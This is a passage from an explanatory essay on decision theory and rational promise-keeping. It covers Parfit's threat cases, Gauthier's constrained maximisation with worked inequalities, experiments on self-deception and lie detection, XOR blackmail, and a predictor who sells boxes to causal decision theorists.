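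G2 also proves too much. The master gained from being a threat-fulfiller for as long as he had a slave. If he could become a threat-fulfiller only by believing that carrying out threats is rational, G2 implies that it was rational for him to set off the bomb. G2 also implies that both men acted rationally in their quarrel over a coconut, even though the quarrel killed them.

Parfit begins a later essay by saying that Gauthier was not convinced, and then returns to the island. Gauthier's test from the toxin puzzle, which compares carrying out a plan with never having made it, gives odd results there. If the master slips up the day after the slave frees himself, refusing means death instead of a long life of slavery, so on this test the slave should hand over the coconut. If the master slips up after thirty years, those years of freedom may be worth more than a whole life of slavery, so the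 slave should refuse and die. But he has had those thirty years whatever he does now, so they seem a poor reason to refuse and die.

The former slave might have avoided the problem with a more precise disposition, to ignore all threats except those made out of forgetfulness. His master, being transparent, could not pretend to have forgotten. But if there were a hypnotist on the island, the master could have himself hypnotized to forget, and would soon enslave the man again.

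In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell retells the story with two neighbours, Tom and Joe. Tom straps on a bomb and orders Joe to shine his shoes, and Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats. A commenter objects that Joe does not need to be irrational and only needs Tom to believe that he is. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, saying that it would be best to appear to have such dispositions while remaining prudent, but that transparent people cannot do this. The commenter adds that once Tom believes that Joe will ignore threats, Joe's strategy is no longer irrational, because each man is making the best response to the other. This is true while Tom leaves Joe alone, since Joe then has no threats to ignore, but not once Tom makes a threat that he is certain to carry out.

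Parfit's third principle concerns false theories:

**G3.** If a false theory about rationality implies that you should make yourself believe something, this supports the belief.

Parfit thinks that anyone who argues from the Self-interest Theory that costly promises are rational must rely on G3, because accepting that conclusion requires regarding the theory as false. G3 is plainly wrong, since a false theory might recommend believing that the Earth is flat, and that recommendation would not be evidence about the Earth's shape.

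Gauthier need not rely on G3. He can keep the Self-interest Theory's aim, a life that goes as well as possible, and reject only its claim that each act must serve that aim. He would then be arguing from something he believes to be true. But he would still have to show that if a way of thinking is useful, each act it leads to is rational. The coconut case is a counterexample to that step, so his argument depends on whether he can explain why the man should give up the coconut.

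### What would happen if everyone changed

In an appendix, Parfit asks which dispositions people would choose if everyone were transparent and never self-denying. He thinks each person would probably gain by becoming trustworthy, by ignoring threats and, at least to begin with, by fulfilling threats. Becoming trustworthy often also benefits the people one makes agreements with, whereas fulfilling threats brings gains at someone else's expense. Ignoring threats only protects a person from losing to threat-fulfillers.

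Everyone would be better off if everyone became trustworthy. But if everyone learned to fulfil their own threats and ignore other people's, threats would become useless, and any slip could be disastrous. Each person might gain by learning to do this whatever the others did, but everyone would be worse off if they all did it. Parfit suggests that this is why people think morality requires them to be trustworthy but not to be threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers.

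### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

A theory is *indirectly self-defeating* for someone if trying to achieve the aim it gives them makes them achieve it less well. The Self-interest Theory is indirectly self-defeating for the stranded driver. A theory is *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should make themselves believe some other theory. In the world of lie detectors, the Self-interest Theory might be self-effacing too, because if everyone could change their beliefs and followed its advice, nobody would still believe it.

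Parfit argues that this would not be a failure by the theory's own standard. Each person would have done what the theory recommends and would have a better life as a result. The theory gives people the aim of living well, and that aim does not include having true beliefs about rationality if false ones would serve them better. Parfit admits that the truth about rationality would then be depressingly convoluted, but he thinks we can only hope, not assume, that it is simpler.

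The same reasoning applies to decision theories. A CDT agent who expected to meet many accurate predictors might have good causal reasons to make herself believe FDT. On Parfit's view, this would not show that FDT is true or that CDT is false.

Self-effacement has a practical drawback. If the lie detectors broke down, the hypnotised would go on keeping burdensome promises that no longer benefited them. They would also have forgotten why they started, so they would not know there was anything to reconsider.

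### Readers of beliefs and predictors of acts

The man who hires Parfit's hypnotist really will keep his promises, so he does not deceive the people he makes agreements with. If the Self-interest Theory is true, he does have a false belief about rationality. The stranded driver could instead pay a hypnotist to make him believe falsely that he will pay for his ride. Parfit's original case rules this out by assumption. Without that assumption, the result depends on what the stranger can detect.

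| What the traveller makes himself believe | Passes a lie detector? | Satisfies an accurate predictor? | What he does at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| That he will pay, although he will not | Yes | No | Refuses |
| That paying is rational, but only until he gets home | Yes | No | Refuses |
| That paying is rational, for long enough to act on it | Yes | Yes | Pays |

With the values used for the hitchhiker and a 99% accurate lie detector, an ordinary refuser has an expected payoff of $10,000. A refuser who sincerely believes that he will pay has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, slightly more than a real payer's $989,010. So self-deception works better than trustworthiness against a rescuer who reads only beliefs. Further questions would not expose the self-deceived refuser, because he has forgotten the hypnotist and would sincerely deny having seen one.

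His success depends on enough other sincere travellers paying. Suppose the ride costs the rescuer $200 in time and trouble and the fare is $1,000. If we ignore the detector's rare errors, she gains on average as long as more than one in five of the travellers who pass the test later pay. If fewer do, she should stop relying on the test and look for better evidence of whether travellers will pay.

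The trick works better for a CDT agent than for an FDT agent. Once in town, the CDT agent refuses to pay whether or not she remembers the hypnosis. An FDT agent who remembered it would also refuse, because she would know that the driver had read an implanted belief and that her rescue did not depend on whether she would pay. But she has forgotten the hypnosis and thinks the driver read an accurate forecast of her choice, so she pays, and she has wasted the hypnotist's fee.

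### Whether people who persuade themselves persuade others

There is some evidence that people deceive themselves in this way without a hypnotist. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes what he says does not show the signs of conscious lying. He also avoids the mental effort of lying, and other people may punish him less if they discover the truth. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers appeal to divisions within the mind, such as that between conscious and unconscious memories.

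In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the hypothesis on 288 people in Munich. The participants solved pattern puzzles from an intelligence test and were ranked within groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had finished in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later be the interviewers, did not know about this yet. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two and was paid in a way that rewarded accurate reports of what they believed.

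Since exactly half of the participants finished in the top two, perfectly calibrated estimates would have averaged 50%. The contestants' average was 62.0% and the other group's was 57.8%. Both groups were overconfident, the contestants more so, apparently because they expected to have to persuade someone. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it loses significance without one future interviewer who estimated a 5% chance. A follow-up with 400 new participants is more convincing, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (p = 0.006). The researchers also looked for other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence for them.

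To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers had to vary it at random. They showed each contestant a coloured ball that had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether he or she had finished in the top two. Some contestants therefore became more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then sat in front of four interviewers in turn and spoke a single sentence stating the probability that he or she was in the top two.

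Among the 96 contestants who met untrained interviewers, each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was still 0.29 points when the researchers held the contestant's stated probability constant. The interviewers seem to have picked up something from the contestants' manner as well as their words.

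The two results together suggest roughly how much contestants gained by deceiving themselves. If the confidence they gave themselves worked like the confidence they got from a lucky ball, an increase of 4.2 points would raise an interviewer's estimate by about 1.3 points, and the 6.4 points in the follow-up would raise it by about 2. These gains are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake in the desert.

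The hitchhiker's driver is an expert at reading faces, but the experiment was inconclusive about such experts. In a third of the sessions, the interviewers first read a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. By chance, very few of the contestants these interviewers met had seen a misleading ball, so the researchers could not separate the effects of confidence and ability.

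Later experiments support parts of the hypothesis. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news, and the added confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent test of his theory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their own side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of argument and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The debating results support the claim that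 people who have to argue for something persuade themselves of it, but not the claim that this makes them more convincing.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, suspects that overconfidence backfires in the long run. He also thinks the term "self-deception" is misleading, because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another. He may well be right about the contestants in Munich, who could become overconfident without deciding to. That would also explain why they didn't need a hypnotist. Parfit's patient needs one to make him forget that he arranged his own belief, but the contestants hadn't arranged theirs.

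The contestants were also making claims about a test they had already taken, so their confidence could not change their scores. A promise is about what the speaker will do later, so someone who becomes sincerely convinced that he will keep it may be more likely to do so. A rescuer who trusts him would then be less mistaken than the interviewers were.

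## Promises between people who can read one another

The stranger who stops for Parfit's driver has to do her part before he does his. Many ordinary exchanges follow the same order, including one David Hume described in 1740 that doesn't involve a desert or a lie detector.

### Farmers, a shepherd and a wolf

One farmer's corn is ripe today, and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from harvesting together. But they have no kindness for each other, and the neighbour expects no help tomorrow if he helps today. Each therefore works alone and loses his harvest. Hume's speaker blames this on a "want of mutual confidence and security".

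The farmer whose corn ripens first is in the hitchhiker's position. Once his own harvest is in, spending a day in his neighbour's field is only a loss to him. John Broome's shepherd wants to buy his flock's passage from a wolf that can read his intentions. He is in the same position once the sheep are safe on the plain and he still has the lamb meant for the wolf. Greene uses the hitchhiker's figures for these cases, so the help or the safe passage is worth $1,000,000 and returning the favour costs $1,000. Once they have the benefit, CDT and EDT agents keep the $1,000 and an FDT agent gives it up.

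By Parfit's definition of a threat, the wolf is trading for the lamb, though it may seem to be extorting it. Carrying out a threat in his sense would be worse for both sides, but a wolf that attacks at least catches a scrawny sheep. A shepherd who had learned to ignore threats would gain nothing here, because the wolf would attack him anyway.

Thomas Hobbes had raised the general problem in 1651 through a character called the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement after the other side has kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes two replies that do not require changing ordinary decision theory. One is that the Foole has overlooked a drawback of cheating, such as guilt. The other, which was Hume's, is that people will stop dealing with him. Suppose that cheating a partner who keeps the agreement is worth 3, that each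 side gets 2 if both keep it, and that each gets 1 if neither does. If nobody will ever cooperate again with someone who has cheated once, then keeping the agreement brings 2 in every round, while cheating brings 3 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is one half or more.

Neither reply works for two strangers without consciences who will never meet again. David Gauthier wanted a reply that would work even for them.

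### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier developed his answer for the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses the act with the best expected result for herself. She defects in a prisoner's dilemma if her choice gives her no evidence about the other player's. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if she expects the other player to do the same and would gain from mutual cooperation. With anyone she expects to defect, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so others can exploit her only by fooling her. Someone who keeps agreements to protect her reputation is not a constrained maximiser, because she is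 still choosing the act she expects to benefit her most in the long run.

The constrained maximiser thinks of her act as her part in what Gauthier calls a joint strategy, a combination of acts with one for each person. The two people need not have talked. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that their agreement can be hypothetical, meaning the one they would have reached if they had been able to bargain rationally and bind themselves to the result.

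Gauthier also distinguishes people by the terms they will accept. A *broadly compliant* person will cooperate on any terms that leave her better off than no cooperation, while a *narrowly compliant* person insists on terms that are nearly fair. According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Gauthier thought only narrow compliance rational among equally rational people, because others can easily take advantage of a broadly compliant person. The hitchhiker faced this danger when the driver could name his own price.

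Gauthier considered an argument that straightforward maximisation must be the better disposition because, whatever others do, a straightforward maximiser does as well as a constrained maximiser if they defect and better if they cooperate. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) examines this argument alongside the one Gauthier preferred, that others will cooperate only with people they take to be constrained. The disagreement repeats the one over dominance in Newcomb's problem. The argument for straightforward maximisation holds other people's behaviour fixed while varying the agent's disposition, although their behaviour responds to what they can see of that disposition.

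Game theorists have sometimes objected that Gauthier contradicts himself, because a payoff is by definition whatever a rational player maximises. Sugden replies that we can measure what each outcome is worth to a person from the choices she makes when nobody else is involved. This leaves open whether she should choose the highest payoff when she is dealing with someone else.

### How readable people have to be

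If everyone's disposition were visible, the choice between constrained and straightforward maximisation would be easy. Two constrained maximisers would cooperate, and every other pair would defect. A constrained maximiser would therefore never do worse than a straightforward one, and would do better whenever she met another constrained maximiser.

Parfit pointed out to Gauthier that an early version of Gauthier's theory relied on people being transparent in this way. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier therefore assumed that people are only *translucent*, meaning that others can identify their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He then worked out how readable people must be for his argument to work.

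His payoffs are 1 for defecting against someone who cooperates, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with someone who defects. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, with probability *p* they recognise each other and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability *q* she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser and he exploits her; otherwise both defect.

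Everyone can count on at least 1/3 except a constrained maximiser who is fooled. She gains an extra 1/3 when she cooperates successfully and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her, so her expected payoff is

1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 each time he fools a constrained one:

1/3 + r × q × 2/3

Taking 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3, constraint pays when

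rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

Moving the *q* terms to the right gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p/q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 |

The required ratio falls as constrained maximisers become more common, but with these payoffs it never falls below 2. If people cannot tell the dispositions apart at all, *p* equals *q* and constraint is never advantageous.

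Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. In a town where half the people are constrained maximisers, they average 0.433 and straightforward maximisers average 0.400. If only a quarter are constrained, they average 0.350 and straightforward maximisers average 0.367. The two dispositions do equally well when one third of people are constrained. Above that share, each person has reason to become constrained, and the gain grows as more people do so, while below it each has reason to give up constraint. Gauthier said that constraint would not pay in a world of Fooles. Sugden notes that Gauthier's confidence about our world rests on informal guesses about how readable people are and how many are already constrained.

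The threshold also depends heavily on what is at stake. Gauthier's payoffs describe two people who can each give the other something worth 2/3 at a cost of 1/3, so the help is worth only twice what it costs. If it is worth *k* times what it costs, the same reasoning gives

p/q > (rk + 1 − r) / (r(k − 1))

With Greene's figures, *k* is 1,000, and in a half-constrained population the ratio only has to exceed 1.002. Even people who are barely readable would then do better by being constrained.

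Hume's farmers act at different times, which changes the calculation again. The farmer who harvests first receives help before deciding whether to return it, so nobody can exploit him. If his chance of receiving help is *p* when he would return it and *q* when he would not, being willing to return it benefits him only if p/q is greater than k/(k − 1). This threshold is 2 with Gauthier's payoffs and about 1.001 with Greene's, the same as for the hitchhiker. The neighbour bears all the risk and should help only if the chance of getting help back is greater than 1/*k*.

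### What the inequality leaves out

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the argument to allow for accidental exploitation. Gauthier assumes that two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect. In practice, one might trust the other without being recognised herself, and get nothing. The inequality still holds if each person's errors are independent, with *p* reinterpreted as the chance that one constrained maximiser trusts another, and *q* as the chance that she trusts a straightforward maximiser. When only one of two constrained maximisers trusts the other, their payoffs are 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 each would get if neither trusted the other.

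Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument fits only a single rational person entering a population of rule-followers. Gauthier has her take the others' dispositions as given, but if they are rational too, they choose theirs at the same time, and *r* depends on what they choose. In a population where everyone is straightforward, anyone who changes alone will sometimes be fooled and will never find a partner. Everyone therefore has reason to stay straightforward, even though they would all do better if they all changed.

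Uzan-Milofsky raises a different difficulty with an example from the 2004 Olympics. Suppose all the athletes in a race agree not to take steroids, and one of them comes to suspect a single competitor. He can recognise the cheat, but he cannot take steroids against that competitor and run clean against the rest. Recognition protects a constrained maximiser only if she can treat different people differently, which is possible between two farmers but not among taxpayers.

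According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier came to think in the 1990s that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start. He turned to problems of assurance, in which people act in sequence and need to trust one another's plans. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, also regards the original theory as limited to simultaneous exchanges, and extends it to people who act first. His example is someone who builds a lighthouse in a society with no central authority to pay for it. He argues that building it can be rational if she can expect the people who benefit to respond as constrained maximisers, and that they are then obliged to do so. The builder bears the same risk as Hume's neighbour, so the strength of the argument depends on her evidence about how the beneficiaries will respond.

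### McClennen's resolute choice

Gauthier drew on Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) when he changed his approach. McClennen defends a version of resolution, one of the two views that Bratman wanted to avoid. His *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset, and later carries it out because she adopted it. A *sophisticated* chooser considers only plans she expects to carry out.

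A sophisticated farmer knows that he will not want to work in his neighbour's field tomorrow, so he either rejects the plan to exchange help or pays to bind himself, perhaps by leaving a deposit with the miller that he will lose if he stays at home. A resolute farmer plans to exchange help and does so, without the cost of a deposit. McClennen called his book a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

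McClennen defends resolute choice only where both the earlier and the later self do better than they would under sophisticated choice. The farmer meets this condition, because even after a day's unpaid work he is far better off than if he had harvested alone. So McClennen, like Gauthier in his later work, compares keeping the plan with never having had it. Bratman's objection, that the comparison should be with dropping the plan now, applies to both.

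Constrained maximisation and resolute choice differ in how much they depend on other people. Constrained maximisation is a way of dealing with others, and Gauthier defends it by the partners it attracts. Resolute choice also applies to someone alone with a plan. A diner who has decided to have one drink benefits from being resolute whether or not anyone can read her. But in the farmers' case, however resolute the first farmer is, his neighbour will help only if the neighbour can tell that he is resolute.

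### From a useful disposition to a rational act

The inequality compares two dispositions, so even if constraint brings better results, it doesn't show that acting on the disposition is rational. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument of *Morals by Agreement* in two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it brings the best results one can get in dealing with others, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics generally attack the second step. The farmer's disposition has already brought in his harvest by the time he has to act on it. Parfit's former slave had excellent reason to become a threat-ignorer, but he still seems foolish to die over a coconut.

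Gauthier replied that critics assume without argument that the standard of maximising applies to single acts. He accepted that standard for someone choosing alone. He then applied it to the choice of a disposition, and concluded that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that a rational person would choose. This choice is partly a figure of speech, since Sugden notes that Gauthier called it a heuristic device for the requirement that a rational disposition be the one that maximises utility. Gauthier also held that a fully rational person can examine her own way of deliberating and change it if another would serve her better. Someone who still applied the standard of maximising to single acts at harvest time would not have made that change.

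This reply shows that Gauthier's view is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. In the two towns described above, a constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one where half the people are constrained and worse where only a quarter are. On Gauthier's account, cooperating can therefore be rational in one town and irrational in the other, even if the person is certain in both that her partner will cooperate. Yet the number of trustworthy people nearby doesn't change what she will get from cooperating or defecting with this partner. Gauthier could answer that it affected whether she should be the kind of person who cooperates, which for him is the question that matters. Someone who thinks acts should be judged by their own results will still be unconvinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such attempts to reform decision theory the least influential of the replies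 to the Foole.

The first step also has a gap. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, complains that Gauthier does not explain how people come to internalise the disposition, and Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone could produce it. In Parfit's world of lie detectors, a hypnotist instilled it. In ordinary life it presumably comes mostly from upbringing and conscience, which leaves the question of whether other people can tell that someone has it.

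### How well people predict cooperation

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then confidentially played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, three times Gauthier's.

About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Of the partners whom people expected to cooperate, 81% cooperated. Of those whom people expected to defect, 57% defected, compared with 26% of partners overall, so the subjects clearly had some ability to tell who would defect. But their forecasts were right only about 76% of the time, and always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time.

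These percentages give the chance of being trusted for each kind of behavior, which is what we need to apply Gauthier's inequality. People expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected, a ratio of 1.5. With a cooperative share of 74% and these payoffs, the ratio would have to exceed about 2.4 for constraint to pay. If all the cooperators had acted on forecasts of this quality, they would have averaged about $1.50 a game and the defectors about $1.88. Constraint would have paid only if help had been worth at least 3.75 times its cost. The experiment suggests that honest people do better where cooperation brings large gains but worse when the stakes are as close as Gauthier's, though it is often described as good news for honest people.

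Experiments on lie detection give a lower figure. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Without aids such as a polygraph, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they believed 53% of the lies. If a driver in the desert judged promises this well, an honest hitchhiker would have a 61% chance of rescue and a liar a 53% chance. The disposition to pay would be worth about $609,000 and the disposition to refuse $530,000, so she would still have reason to be honest. With the same judges in Hume's fields, a farmer would have reason to be honest only if the help were worth nearly eight times the work of returning it.

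These judges mostly watched strangers, who often had little to lose, make statements about facts, opinions or feelings, so the figures are only a rough guide to promises. Expertise seems to help less than the desert story suggests. Paul Ekman, the driver in the later version of that story, and Maureen O'Sullivan tested professional groups in *Who Can Catch a Liar?* (1991). Only the Secret Service agents did better than chance, at 64% correct. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small samples and selective publication may have exaggerated even the weak signs of lying reported in earlier research.

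People may predict one another better from what they volunteer than from their faces. In *Promises and Cooperation* (2010), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a television game show that ended in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Players who promised to cooperate without being asked were more likely to do so, but promises that the host had prompted did not predict cooperation. A driver who asks the hitchhiker whether she will pay therefore gets the less informative kind of promise.

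### Whether promises change what people do

Talking helps people both predict one another and cooperate. Daniel Balliet's review *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect, and that talking face to face raised it much more than writing did.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg looked at promises more closely in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using an exchange much like the farmers'. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the second. The second could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. Because of the die, a first player who got nothing could not be sure the second had cheated. Without messages, 56% of first players trusted their partners, and 44% of second players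 chose to roll. When second players could send a written message beforehand, the figures rose to 74% and 67%.

The second players had to choose before learning whether their partners had trusted them, so the game is closer to a closed Newcomb problem than to the choice in town. Some who would roll without knowing might refuse if they knew the money was already theirs.

Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that guilt explains the effect, because people dislike disappointing expectations they have raised. Christoph Vanberg separated the promise from the expectation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). After the players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners, who did not know about the switch and might have received a promise from somebody else. Players treated a new partner who had received such a promise less generously than a partner they had made a promise to themselves,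 although both partners expected the same. Many people seem to dislike breaking their own word, which is the kind of preference Greene removed from the hitchhiker's case.

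## Two predictors who take money from evidential and causal agents

People who can predict one another's behaviour can exchange favours for mutual benefit, but someone can also use accurate predictions to take money and give nothing back. Decision theorists have imagined one predictor who does this to agents who follow EDT and another who does it to those who follow CDT. Neither predictor lies, and each victim knows exactly how the scheme works.

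### The truthful letter

The scheme against EDT first appeared in a paper by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the victim is a computer program that trades shares. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with a house. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. In the letter, he explains the scheme and tells her that he has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

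- The house is sound, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

If neither is true, he sends nothing. Philosophers call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". The name is misleading, because the predictor did not bring the termites and will do nothing to the house if she refuses. He makes no threat, so a policy of ignoring threats does not apply.

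Suppose that he never errs. There are four possibilities:

| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If she follows EDT, she pays when the letter arrives. People who receive it and pay always have sound houses, while people who receive it and refuse always have termites. Paying is therefore evidence that her loss is $1,000, and refusing is evidence that it is $1,000,000.

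A CDT agent refuses. The termites are either there or not, and paying would leave her $1,000 poorer in both cases.

An FDT agent also refuses. The output of her decision function affects the predictor's forecast, and so affects whether she receives the letter, but it has no effect on the termites. She therefore compares the two rows of the table. If *t* is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, the expected losses are:

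Payer: 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

Refuser: 1,000,000t

Being a payer adds $1,000(1 − t) to the expected loss and does not protect the house. Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 even when she has termites and no letter comes, which slightly overstates her loss but does not change the ranking. The gap is much larger in the original version, where the program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. A payer's expected loss is 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million, while a refuser's is $0.6 million.

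CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares show this by asking what would have happened if an agent who had termites and refused to pay had paid instead. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that a predictor who never errs had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that she would have had the termites but no letter. For both agents, the letter is a free and accurate warning to call an exterminator.

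The scheme works even with an imperfect predictor. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that his forecasts are 99% accurate. About one in 10,000 people who receive a letter and pay have termites, compared with half of those who receive one and refuse. The EDT agent expects to lose about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses. Even at 60% accuracy, her probability of having termites is about 0.7% if she pays and 1.5% if she refuses. That difference is worth about $8,200 to her, so she still pays.

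### Evidential replies

An evidential theorist can point out that the agent already has the letter. This rules out two of the four possibilities, and in the other two, people who pay end up $999,000 better off than people who refuse. The gap arises because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when they have termites. Among all homeowners, payers have termites exactly as often as refusers and lose more money on average. An evidential theorist can say that one-boxers as a group get rich in Newcomb's problem, but can't say that payers as a group do better here.

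The tickle defence does not help either. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent who knew her own motives perfectly would still pay, because the evidence about the termites comes from what she does, not from any feeling that precedes it.

Another way to amend EDT is to require that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best given that the agent has decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this does not help, because even an agent who knows she is going to pay will prefer to pay. They are right if the predictor forecasts her final act, including any last-minute change of mind, because backing out would still be evidence of termites. But if he forecasts only her decision, an agent who has decided to pay can be sure that the house is sound and would save $1,000 by backing out, so only refusing is ratifiable.

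She could also judge whole policies by the probabilities she had before the letter arrived. She would then refuse, and in the desert case she would pay the driver after reaching town. This position is coherent, but it gives up EDT's rule of conditioning on what one has observed.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that the letter counts against EDT, but that their own case counts against it more strongly. In their case, a kidnapped man named John can pay $1 to make his warning light red in any later round. This needs no exotic predictor, since John only has to know that he would act the same way each time. He also tampers with the signal himself, whereas the woman with the letter only responds to one.

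They avoid the dispute over how John should revise his beliefs by adding a second coin, which makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that he never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light, which is equally likely to belong to either round. If he is someone who does not pay, such a light appears in 90% of the cases where he will be tortured and 10% of those where he will go free, so his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, his tampering raises the second round's figures to 99% and 19%. Averaged over the two rounds, they are 94.5% and 14.5%, and his probability of torture is

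0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) = 0.867

EDT therefore recommends that John pay if he values a fall of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of torture more than the money. Yet the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who pays a company for extra false warnings so that each warning will worry her less. They acknowledge that EDT would not recommend buying false warnings for the future. John pays because paying is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round, in which case the light he now sees is only weak evidence that he will be tortured.

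Questions about self-location could also affect what EDT recommends when the letter arrives. If the predictor makes his forecast by simulating the woman as she reads it, she may be the simulation. The simulated woman reads the letter whether or not there are termites. On one view, reading it therefore gives her no evidence about termites, so her probability of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, and even EDT recommends refusing. On a view that gives more weight to possibilities with more readers, the probability is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so EDT still recommends paying.

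Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice to John. They distrust ratifiability requirements partly because such requirements sometimes forbid every available act. Causal theorists face the same difficulty with a predictor who sells boxes.

### The seller of boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ends up with less than a one-boxer but never loses money. She can say that she did the best she could with the boxes the predictor gave her. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which she could walk away at no cost but chooses to lose money instead.

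A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money. On average he receives 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing.

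A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy Box 1 or Box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

P(money in Box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in Box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since the three probabilities add to 1, these two add to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. At least one box therefore seems worth $1.50 or more, a profit of at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he chose is probably empty.

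The seller doesn't need to be 75% accurate. A CDT agent always buys one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing, and with any higher accuracy she can make money by offering a smaller prize. With 55% accuracy, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and she pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 per $1 sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most people follow exploitable patterns in rock-paper-scissors. One online program that predicts its opponents' moves had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

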